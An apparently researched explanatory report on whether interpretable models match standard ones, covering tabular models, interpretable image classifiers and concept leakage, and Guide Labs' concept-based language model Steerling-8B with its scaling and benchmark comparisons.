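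Most of the difficulty is in steps 2 and 3. Whether simple models lie close to complex ones depends on the problem, and a mathematically simple model isn't always one a person can read. No one can measure the whole Rashomon set for a large network either. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb from the same research, which is that if many different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large. That is true of TabArena's credit data, where EBM matches deep networks, but not of its chemical data, where EBM doesn't match them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared only interpretable models, over 216 datasets, and also found that results depended on the problem. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas, led at predicting quantities, but no method led consistently at classification.

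Breiman himself drew the opposite conclusion, that accuracy generally required complex models. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was grading CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds trees with shortcuts instead of optimising the whole tree. Modern algorithms can find sparse, accurate trees that CART misses. She says Breiman should not have assumed that no good tree existed just because CART couldn't find one. The same objection applies to the argument that interpretable networks can't match standard ones because they haven't replaced them.

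### Noise and raw inputs

Later work connects the Rashomon effect to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that no column can predict. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, and complex models then do worse on new data than on their training data. Analysts respond by choosing a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. For one form of linear regression, the paper proves that adding noise to the inputs increases this fraction. But a larger fraction alone doesn't show that the best simple model matches the best complex one, because the fraction can grow when the class shrinks.

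A short calculation shows more directly why noise helps simple models. Suppose a complex model captures the true pattern exactly, and a simple one disagrees with it on a share d of cases. If chance reverses each outcome with probability q, the complex model's error is q and the simple model's is

q + d(1 − 2q)

When d is 10%, the simple model is ten percentage points worse with no noise, four points worse when q is 30%, and one point worse when q is 45%. A one-point difference is hard to detect in a test on 1,000 cases. Arrests and loan defaults are noisy in this way, so a large advantage for complex models would be surprising.

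The calculation also implies that the advantage disappears when labels are clean. An extreme example is a table with ten random yes-or-no columns, where the label is whether the number of yeses is odd. No single column or pair of columns helps predict the label, so an additive model with pairwise terms does no better than chance, while a model that combines all ten can be right every time. Real tables are rarely this extreme, but Rudin accepts the general point. She writes that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent in problems without noise. She includes computer vision and language among these problems and agrees that very complex networks dominate there.

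Language doesn't fit that category well. A label like "this review is positive" may be nearly certain given the text, but language models have to predict the next token, which is much less certain. At Guide Labs' loss floor of 1.857, even a perfect predictor would typically give the correct token a probability of only about 16%. Simple models don't do well at this task, so noise alone isn't enough to make them competitive. The more important condition is probably step 2 of the existence argument, that some simple model comes close to the complex one.

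Whether that condition holds depends heavily on the columns. "Number of prior offences" is a useful column because someone has already gone through the records, decided which events count and added them up, so a single curve can capture most of what matters. The brightness of one pixel has no such stable meaning, because the same object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a curve for each pixel would be useless however well an algorithm fitted it. Rudin makes the related point in her 2018 paper that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the data are raw pixels and sound, but much less when the columns already mean something. Interpretable models therefore do well on tables partly because people did the hardest step, creating meaningful columns, before training began.

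Rudin supports interpretable models with the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The data included typed repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Much larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and building better columns, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models. But an engineer could also use a readable model to repair the data and then train an opaque one on the result. The opaque model would probably gain little on noisy records like these, but it might gain a good deal on something like the chemical data.

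## Do interpretable image classifiers match standard ones?

Interpretable image classifiers often come within two or three percentage points of the accuracy of comparable standard networks, and sometimes equal it. But some of the closest matches are less interpretable than intended, because their human-labeled parts also carry information that the labels don't describe.

An image classifier has to turn pixels into meaningful features, such as "wing" or "wheel", whereas most tables already contain meaningful features. The four best-known interpretable designs all do this with many layers of learned weights, usually adapted from a standard network called the backbone.

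Researchers usually compare classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, or on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which one of its first five choices is right. The figures below date from 2018 to 2024, so they compare each design with the standard networks of its time. Training procedures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

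| Design | What people can read | Backbone and test | Interpretable | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | What each small patch adds to each category's score | ResNet-50, ImageNet top-5 | 87.6% | about 93% |
| B-cos network | What each pixel adds, for one image at a time | ResNet-50, ImageNet top-1 | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| B-cos network | The same | ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet top-1 | 77.5% | 82.5% |
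| ProtoPNet | Which training patches the image resembles | ResNet-34, birds | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained together | Scores for named attributes | Inception-v3, birds | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained separately | The same | Inception-v3, birds | 76.0% | 82.5% |

### Evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced the BagNet, which works like this:

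1. Divide the image into small overlapping patches, for instance 33 by 33 pixels.
2. Convert each patch into 2,048 numbers with a modified ResNet-50 that has no access to the rest of the image.
3. Turn those numbers into a score for every category with a linear classifier.
4. Average each category's scores over all patches, and choose the category with the highest average.

Because the last step is an average, a map of the patch scores shows exactly where the evidence for a category came from. Brendel and Bethge used such maps to find out why their models made mistakes. The models often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A picture of a miniskirt with lettering on it was classified as a book jacket. Nobody can read how the modified ResNet-50 gets from a patch's pixels to its scores, but a patch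 is small enough that a person can look at it and guess.

Relying on small patches makes BagNets considerably less accurate. With 33-pixel patches, a BagNet's top-5 accuracy is 87.6%, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, it falls to 80.5%, roughly the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

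Part of the accuracy gap probably comes from the same restriction that makes the model readable. An average ignores how the patches fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would count as better evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle. VGG-16, an older standard network, worked in a rather similar way. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when Brendel and Bethge scrambled the images into textures that people found hard to recognise. But in deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts of the image interacted more strongly. A BagNet rules out these interactions, which make it hard to say how much any one part of an image contributed.

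### One linear map per image

B-cos networks let distant parts of an image interact and still give an exact account of each pixel's contribution. An ordinary unit's weighted sum equals the length of its weights w times the length of its inputs x times the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, fix the length of w at 1 and multiply by the cosine again:

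output = |x| · cos θ · |cos θ|^(B−1)

With B set to 2, a unit's output is 0.81 times the length of x when the cosine is 0.9, but only 0.09 times when the cosine is 0.3. A unit can produce a large output only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the images.

For any one image, every cosine is just a number. Each layer is then an ordinary matrix, and multiplying all the matrices together gives a single one:

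y = M_L ··· M_2 M_1 x = W(x) x

The row of W(x) for "goldfinch" shows how much each pixel added to the goldfinch score, and these contributions sum exactly to the score. To make the sum exact, the designers remove biases, the constants that layers normally add.

An ordinary network built from the max(0, ·) function also reduces to one matrix per image if it has no biases, but the matrix is usually hard for people to interpret. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference by arranging nine images from different categories in a grid and calculating how much of the positive contribution to a category's score came from the image of that category. The share was 21% for a standard ResNet-18 and 87% for a B-cos version.

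The map is still less informative than it appears. It holds for only one image. Painting over a bird's beak changes the cosines and therefore the whole matrix, so the beak's contribution doesn't predict how far the score will fall. Training can also make an exact map useless. Böhle and colleagues found that in some of their networks, the edges of the image added a large amount to every category's score, and the object itself subtracted from the scores of the wrong categories. The maps showed this correctly, so they highlighted image edges instead of birds. Changing the training target fixed the problem.

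How closely B-cos networks match standard ones depends on the architecture and the length of training. The ResNet-50 version trails by 0.2 points after a short training run and by 1.4 after a longer one (79.5% against 80.9%). ConvNeXt-Tiny trails by 5.0. Among vision transformers, which are transformers applied to images, the smallest trails by 10.3 points, but the large ones are all within a point of their standard versions. Böhle and colleagues suggest that tuning the training procedure as carefully for B-cos networks as for ConvNeXt would shrink the ConvNeXt gap. That is plausible, but tuning may not be the only cause. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 improved the maps but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

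Developers no longer have to train a B-cos network from scratch. Arya and colleagues take a finished standard network, remove the biases, set B to 2 and continue training. On average, the converted networks were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and they reached the same accuracy about five times faster. The converted ResNet-50 was more accurate than the original, at 76.5% compared with 76.1%, but it had had twice as much training. When the standard networks got the same extra training, they were more accurate than the converted ones for 10 of 12 architectures. Their average lead across all 12 was about three quarters of a percentage point.

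Converting a stronger ResNet-50 to a B-cos network lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 77.3%. Retraining the standard version with the same procedure also lowered its accuracy, to 77.7%, so nearly all of the loss came from the retraining procedure and only 0.4 points from the B-cos structure.

The results are less encouraging for CLIP, which matches images to text and so can sort pictures into categories it was never specifically trained to recognise. After Arya and colleagues converted a version of CLIP using ImageNet pictures, its accuracy on ImageNet was 59%, against 60% for the original. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed the larger drops on car models, from 54% to about 38%, and on traffic signs, from 35% to about 20%. The conversion used far less data than CLIP's original training, so more data might close these gaps.

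### Similarity to training patches

BagNet and B-cos maps show where the evidence is, but a person still has to guess what the network found there. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, is meant to answer that as well, by pointing to similar patches in the training images:

1. The backbone turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each corresponding roughly to one region.
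2. The network compares every vector with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each bird species. If d is the distance between a vector and a prototype, their similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the best match in the grid.
4. A final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score.

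During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real photograph of the same species, so every prototype has a corresponding picture. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity score was 6.5 for a stored woodpecker head and 4.4 for a stored wing.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six backbones. It was 1.5 and 2.9 points more accurate than the standard versions of the two oldest backbones, and between 0.3 and 3.5 points less accurate than those of the other four. They also added together the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% accuracy, on par with some of the best models at the time, but this gives a reader three times as many prototypes to check.

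A bigger problem is that d measures the distance between vectors, not between pictures. Brendel and Bethge objected that two patches with similar vectors need not have anything in common that a person would recognise. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that in practice ProtoPNet's comparisons could be misled by carefully designed noise and by the faint artefacts that JPEG compression leaves in an image. In a deep backbone, each of the 49 vectors can also depend on pixels far outside its own region. "This head looks like that head" may therefore mean that the two photographs have similar backgrounds or compression. A BagNet avoids the problem with distant pixels by processing each patch alone, but it is less accurate as a result.

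### Named concepts

Concept bottleneck models go further by using named concepts as the intermediate values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resize one layer of a network so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to predict its concept. For birds, the concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A final layer predicts the species from these alone. People can read and correct the predicted concepts. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" in an X-ray is really an artefact, she can change that value and the model's diagnosis will change accordingly.

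Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. Independent training teaches the final layer on the true attributes. Sequential training first fits the attribute predictor, then teaches the final layer on its predictions. Joint training fits everything at once, by minimising

species loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

On bird images, the standard network had an error of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for joint training, 24.3% for sequential and 24.0% for independent. On knee X-rays, the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the standard one, with an average error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. Radiologists use the same X-ray concepts to grade arthritis, so the concepts probably left out little that mattered for grading.

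### Leakage

The attributes are yes-or-no, but the network usually passes on a graded score between 0 and 1. Suppose it scores "has a red beak" at 0.9 for red-beaked birds with webbed feet and 0.8 for red-beaked birds without. Both scores count as "present", so the concept still tests as accurate. But the final layer can compute 100 × (score − 0.85), which is +5 for birds with webbed feet and −5 for the others, enough to tell two species apart with 99% confidence. A person reading the scores would think the network had used the beak to distinguish the species, when it had used the feet.

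In joint training, a model can lower its total loss by shifting a concept score to help distinguish between species. Scoring a concept that is present at 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the concept loss by 0.12. Koh and colleagues multiply the concept loss by a weight, λ, which they set to 0.01 for birds, so the shift adds only about 0.001 to the total loss. If the shift lets the model tell apart two equally likely species, it lowers the species loss by up to 0.69.

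Researchers soon found leakage in real models. Margeloiu and colleagues showed in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that the concept scores contained more information than the concepts themselves. They blamed joint training and suggested training the concept predictor without reference to the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested that remedy in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so they should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, given only the two scores, told odd from even with 69% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The scores reflected how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which gave the second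 network some information about which digit it was.

In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a model had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but its bottleneck had named concepts for only two of them. Knowing only whether those two numbers are positive allows an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two concept units must have carried information about the third number. Neither adding a spare unit for the missing concept nor removing correlations between units stopped the leakage.

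Other tests measure which pixels a concept score depends on. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that the important pixels for a bird attribute generally weren't where a person would look, and that different attributes often shared the same ones. In one model, the maps of the important pixels for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill were alike. Such maps come from post-hoc methods, which can be wrong, but the result is unsurprising because every member of a species in the bird data has the same attribute labels, even if the wing is out of sight in a particular photograph. The easiest way to predict all 112 attributes may therefore be to recognise the species first, although the model is supposed to predict the species from the attributes. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically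 Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation. On chest X-rays, models used different pixels for different concepts when each image had its own labels, but nearly the same pixels for all of them when the labels were shared across a class.

### What the remedies cost

Leakage means that a model can match a standard one partly by being less interpretable than its designers claim. On the bird task, the independently trained model is 6.5 points less accurate than the standard network, while the joint model is only 2.4 points less accurate. Under independent training, the final layer learns only from true attributes, so it can't learn to use hidden signals. Up to 4.1 points of the joint model's accuracy might therefore come from leakage. The real figure is probably lower, because joint training also reduced the error in attribute predictions from 3.4% to 3.1%. Sequential training,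 which also passes on graded scores, was no more accurate than independent training, so graded scores alone don't seem to have helped on this task.

A simpler remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the final layer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats such "hard" bottlenecks as free of leakage by definition, provided the concepts are also trained separately from the task. Rounding removes the signal in the red-beak example. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. A model with 112 rounded attributes could therefore do quite well even if many of the attributes were misnamed. Labelling every image separately would help with the names, but it would take human labour.

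Later "label-free" versions avoid that labour by having pretrained models propose and score the concepts, so the names are only as reliable as those models. High concept accuracy doesn't guarantee that a score reflects only the named concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a better test, which compares how well the true concepts and the model's concept scores predict the final label. If the scores predict it better, they contain information beyond the named concepts.

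Several newer designs, such as concept embedding models, represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score to recover lost accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage, and measurements in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) agree, though they come from a single training run. Leakage, measured as the extra information about the label in each concept, averaged 0.052 for a plain bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

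## Do language models built around named concepts match standard ones?

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built around named concepts, scores about as well as the weakest open models of its size and well below the best. All of those models used more training compute. Its developer, Guide Labs, doesn't report results for a matching 8B model without the concepts, so the scores can't show how much the concepts lower performance. Smaller experiments that do compare matched models suggest that the loss is modest. But the concept layer in those experiments also has a side channel for information the concepts miss, and removing that channel makes the model clearly worse.

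A bird classifier can work with 112 named attributes. A language model has to write about any subject, so it needs far more concepts and some way to handle what those concepts don't cover.

### How the concept layer works

Steerling has a concept layer between the transformer's last layer and the final matrix, which gives every possible token a score:

1. For each position in the text, the transformer produces its usual list of 4,096 numbers, h.
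2. A small network reads h and gives each of 33,732 named concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Another does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model works out for itself during training.
3. Every concept has its own vector of 4,096 numbers. The layer multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results, giving k̂ for the named concepts and û for the unnamed ones.
4. The remainder, ε = h − k̂ − û, is whatever the concepts failed to reproduce.
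5. The final matrix receives the sum of all three parts.

Since the final matrix only multiplies and adds, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Here W_y is the matrix row for that token. Suppose the named concepts add 2.5 to the score of "ballot", the unnamed ones add 3 and the remainder adds 0.5. The total is 6, and a user can look up how much of the 2.5 came from "state elections". The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, which keeps the list of concepts short enough to inspect.

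The three parts always add up to h, the list the transformer would have passed on without the layer, because the remainder makes up any difference. The split is therefore exact, as it would be for any set of concepts. Assigning random vectors to 33,732 names in a standard model would give an equally exact split that meant nothing. Whether Steerling's split means anything depends on how training shaped the concepts.

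### Training the concepts

Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to restore tokens hidden at random during training rather than to predict the next token. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting from blanks and filling in the one it is most confident about first. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a diffusion model, unlike an ordinary next-token model, is trained on text with blanks, so blanking out a word of the prompt is a fair test of how much that word mattered.

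Training minimises the sum of four losses, which have equal weight:

total = token loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The token loss measures how well the model restores hidden tokens. The concept loss compares the named activations with labels for each passage. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage but not where, so the procedure combines the activations k_t at the hidden positions into one probability:

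P(concept is in the passage) = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

If the activations at two positions are 0.5 and 0.2, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts to keep the same information from appearing in both. During pretraining, these two losses adjusted only the unnamed concepts, not the transformer. A shorter second stage, called mid-training, also penalised correlation between the named part and the remainder.

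None of this rules out leakage, which made some concept bottlenecks for images look more interpretable than they were. To limit this risk, the procedure often replaced the model's own concept predictions with the true labels, which can't carry hidden signals, before passing them on. It did this every time at the start, half the time later in pretraining, and not at all by the end of mid-training. In a trial with a smaller model, Guide Labs phased the labels out completely during pretraining. The model performed just as well, but its concepts matched their names much less closely, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

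### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs found no suitable existing list of concepts. One had 40,000 entries, but they were single words, which can't capture broader or more specialised ideas. So the company built its own list automatically. A language model tagged 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. An algorithm grouped these into 80,000 clusters, and the team discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model then named the rest, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to new text and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

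Most of the concepts are topics, and 38% belong to science. About 80 describe tone, 38 concern references to demographic groups, and eight are categories relevant to AI alignment. A list of topics can help explain why "ballot" is a more likely next word than "bullet", but it is less likely to explain how the model worked out a sum or to show whether it was trying to mislead someone.

The labels are also rather noisy. Another language model rated how well the assigned concepts fitted their passages, and the average was 2.94 on a scale where 3 means "moderately present". In earlier stages, human ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the automatic ones, so the true quality may be somewhat better.

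In a small study, nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages and judged whether they formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written. So the library contains many recognisable ideas with reasonable names. But the study tested names against words from the labelled passages, so it did not show whether Steerling's internal variable for "state elections" carries only information about state elections.

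The measure that comes closest to testing this rates how well each concept's name matches the tokens its vector favours most. Steerling averages 3.77 out of 5 after mid-training. The same language model wrote the names and rated the matches, so its ratings may be higher than a person's would be. A vector could also favour tokens that match its name and still encode something other than the named concept.

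### How much of a prediction can people read?

The headline measure of readability is "concept contribution", which was 0.876 after mid-training. For a given token, it is

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

where each term is that part's contribution to the score, and the bars mean that negative contributions count as positive. Guide Labs averages this over many predictions.

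The measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so a value of 0.876 does not mean that people can understand 88% of a prediction. If named concepts added 1 to a score, unnamed concepts added 8 and the remainder added 1, the measure would be 90%, but named concepts would account for only 10% of the score. To find out what an unnamed concept stands for, someone has to study it after training, as they would a unit in a standard network.

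The measure can also be high when the concepts' effects cancel out. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1. The final score of 1 equals the remainder's contribution, yet the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but the independence loss would not necessarily prevent it.

Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model recognises named concepts. The annotator assigned only about eight labels per passage on held-out text, out of more than 33,000, so a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts, which is better evidence that the model does learn to recognise them. Still, at eight labels per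 passage, the average concept appears in only about one passage in 4,000. With that AUC, about 150 of the other 3,999 passages would typically rank above the one that contains it.

If the concepts work as their names suggest, activating one should change what the model writes. Guide Labs tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts, combining ratings for the presence of the concept and the quality of the text into a score from 0 to 2. After pretraining, activating a concept directly scored 1.02, while describing it in the prompt scored 1.16. Roughly a third of the concepts, less common ones, never became active however strongly Guide Labs pushed them. Mid-training included practice in responding to direct activation, and the score for that method rose to 1.15. A user can therefore steer Steerling through its concepts, but about as well as prompting worked before mid-training.

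Even a perfect set of concepts would not explain what Steerling's 32 transformer layers compute. If one layer computes an intermediate result at one word and a later layer uses it at another, that result might not appear among the concepts.

### Removing the side channel

The remainder matters a good deal for performance. Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without it, and the loss was worse throughout training without it. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a text, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the remainder, compared with 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the remainder eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The version without the remainder still had its unnamed concepts, so a model that could use only named ones would presumably do even worse.

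This is the most direct evidence in the study that readability can reduce performance, and it is why Steerling kept the remainder. The concern was that the penalty might grow in larger models, but nobody had tested this.

The release post gives a milder impression, reporting that deleting the remainder from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But Steerling had been trained with parts of the remainder randomly dropped, which prepared it for the deletion. Choosing between a few answers is also easier than giving good probabilities to every token, so a model can keep its benchmark scores while its loss gets worse.

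*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the experiment. It described a concept layer that passed on only the named and unnamed parts, with no remainder. It reported that models with and without this layer had almost the same accuracy, and called interpretability a "fixed tax". Six months later, the same company found a large and persistent penalty for leaving the remainder out. Details that changed in between may explain the difference. For example, the later design makes the vectors of the unnamed concepts about 15 times smaller, which leaves them less able to reproduce h. Until someone repeats both experiments under the same conditions, it will remain uncertain how much worse a model performs than a standard one when it has a concept layer and no remainder.

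### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

To measure how the concept layer it adopted affects loss, Guide Labs trained next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. At each of four compute budgets, the team trained models of several sizes and found the size with the lowest loss. It then fitted a curve through the four best results. The concept models' budgets include the arithmetic that the concept layer performs, which makes the comparison fair in an important respect.

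| Family | Compute budgets (operations) | Exponent of loss (90% interval) | Estimated loss floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 6 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^20 | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 1 × 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10^18 to 1 × 10^20 | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
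| Diffusion with concepts | 1 × 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The fitted exponents do not support Guide Labs' conclusion that the concept models follow the standard ones "with the same slope and a small constant gap". In both pairs, the concept models have the steeper slope, and the intervals for the exponents do not overlap. If the fitted curves were right, the ratio of the concept model's loss to the standard model's would fall by about 2% with every tenfold increase in compute for next-token models and by about 4% for diffusion models, so the concept models would eventually achieve lower loss than the standard ones.

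The steeper curve is probably an artefact. The concept library is the same size for every model, so it makes up about 89% of all parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, but only about 4% in Steerling. The smallest concept models therefore do unusually badly, which makes the curve look steeper. Guide Labs gives this explanation and expects the true slope to be shallower. Because the slope is unreliable, it also can't establish that the gap is constant.

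The estimated loss floors have the same problem. The text is equally unpredictable for both kinds of next-token model, so their floors should be equal. The estimates instead imply that adding a concept layer would make text more predictable with unlimited compute. At least one of them must be wrong, and their intervals are wide enough to allow for a large error.

The study's listed compute budgets also cover a narrower range than the stated three orders of magnitude. They span a factor of about 17 for the standard models and 31 for the concept models, and the two ranges overlap only between 10^19 and 10^20 operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the largest concept budget in the study and 760 times the largest standard one. It extends the concept curve, but there is no standard model at that scale to compare it with, so it provides no evidence about the gap between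 the two kinds of model.

Guide Labs charts the loss curves but doesn't put a number on the gap at equal compute. A "small" gap could be easy to miss on a chart and still mean noticeably more compute. At the standard scaling exponent for next-token prediction, and ignoring the irreducible loss, closing a 1% gap in loss takes about 1.2 times the compute, and closing a 2% gap takes about 1.4 times.

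In the study, the penalty did not visibly grow between 10^19 and 10^20 operations for either kind of model. This is useful evidence against the view that the penalty for any readable layer must keep growing with compute. However, it applies only to a layer with a side channel, and most of the range that matters to large laboratories lies above 10^20 operations.

The comparison leaves out the compute used to label the training text. A 0.6-billion-parameter model labelled 1.5 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^21 operations by the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token. That is 2.4% of Steerling's training compute, and later models could reuse the labels. Using diffusion may be a bigger drawback. The study pairs each concept model with a standard model of the same kind, so the measured gap excludes anything lost by switching from next-token prediction to diffusion. A developer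 could add the concept layer to a next-token model, but would lose the trained blank used to test the influence of each word in the prompt.

The layer's share of parameters would fall below 1% in the largest models if the library stayed the same size, but Guide Labs hopes to expand it to millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors, one to detect it and one to represent it. At Steerling's width, a million named concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the entire current model has, unless someone found a way to compress them.

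Whether larger models become more interpretable depends on the measure. In the 2026 study, concept detection, concept contribution, the separation of named from unnamed concepts, and the match between vectors and names all improved with compute. In the 2025 experiments, Ismail and colleagues found that only the separation improved, while detection and the focus of each concept on particular words stayed flat. Instruction tuning also undid some of the separation in Steerling. All of these measures cover only the concept layer, not the transformer underneath, which also gets larger and which nobody can read at any size.

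### How Steerling compares with other 8B models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size, both as a base model, which only continues text, and after instruction tuning, which trains it to answer requests. The compute figures in the table are the company's rough estimates relative to Steerling. In February it estimated that the other models used 2 to 10 times Steerling's compute, and in June 2 to 16 times. The column without maths shows the average of the five base-model tests that are not about mathematics.

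| Model | Training compute | Base model, 7 tests | Without maths, 5 tests | Instruction-tuned, 6 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 | not reported |
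| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 | 55.4 |

Steerling's base model scores about 11% below the other models' average, close to the 10% that the company claims. After instruction tuning, the shortfall is 26%. The base model beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall, but only because of the two maths tests. On the other five tests, it is about two points behind both.

LLaDA is probably the most informative comparison for Steerling, because it is also a diffusion model and had only about twice the compute. Its instruction-tuned version scores 21 points higher than Steerling's. Twice the compute would not normally make that much difference, so something else must have lowered Steerling's score.

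The concepts are one possible cause of the deficit, but Guide Labs identifies others. Only a little over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were maths or code. The training procedure also hid more and more of the text as pretraining went on, until the model had too little context to learn from. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked about halfway through pretraining and then fell by roughly a quarter. In a short trial afterwards, returning to a balanced mixture of hiding rates raised MMLU from 30% to 42%, while continuing with heavy hiding lowered it to 28%. Both runs used the same concept layer, so at least part of the deficit comes from mistakes that a second attempt could avoid.

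Steerling's loss was also higher than the forecast made from the small concept models, at 2.72 instead of 2.61. At the fitted exponent, and again ignoring the floor, that difference is equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. The hiding schedule may explain this gap too, but without a standard 8B model trained on the same data with the same schedule, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed. Training one would have roughly doubled the cost of a run that already used 320 processors for three weeks.

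All of these results come from a company that offers Steerling to customers through its own product. The company has released the weights, so outsiders can check the benchmark scores and test whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. The weights alone aren't enough to make the missing comparison, which requires training another model.

The results are also weak evidence about the largest models. LLaMA3 8B is a small model from 2024, and the company estimates that it used about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 16 times Steerling's compute. A laboratory deciding whether to build a far larger model around concepts would have to extrapolate from the small paired experiments across more than four orders of magnitude in compute.

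### Other readable designs

Several other language models have a readable part that works differently. Guide Labs says two of them, Backpack models and PRISM, are substantially smaller than Steerling, so even if they perfectly matched standard models of the same size, that would be weaker evidence about large models.

Concept bottleneck large language models, or CB-LLMs, most closely resemble the image classifiers. Their developers used ChatGPT to propose concepts for particular datasets, such as film and business reviews or news articles. For news, the categories include sport, business and technology. A short list like this is easy to check and may be enough for classifying news stories, but a model that writes them would need more.

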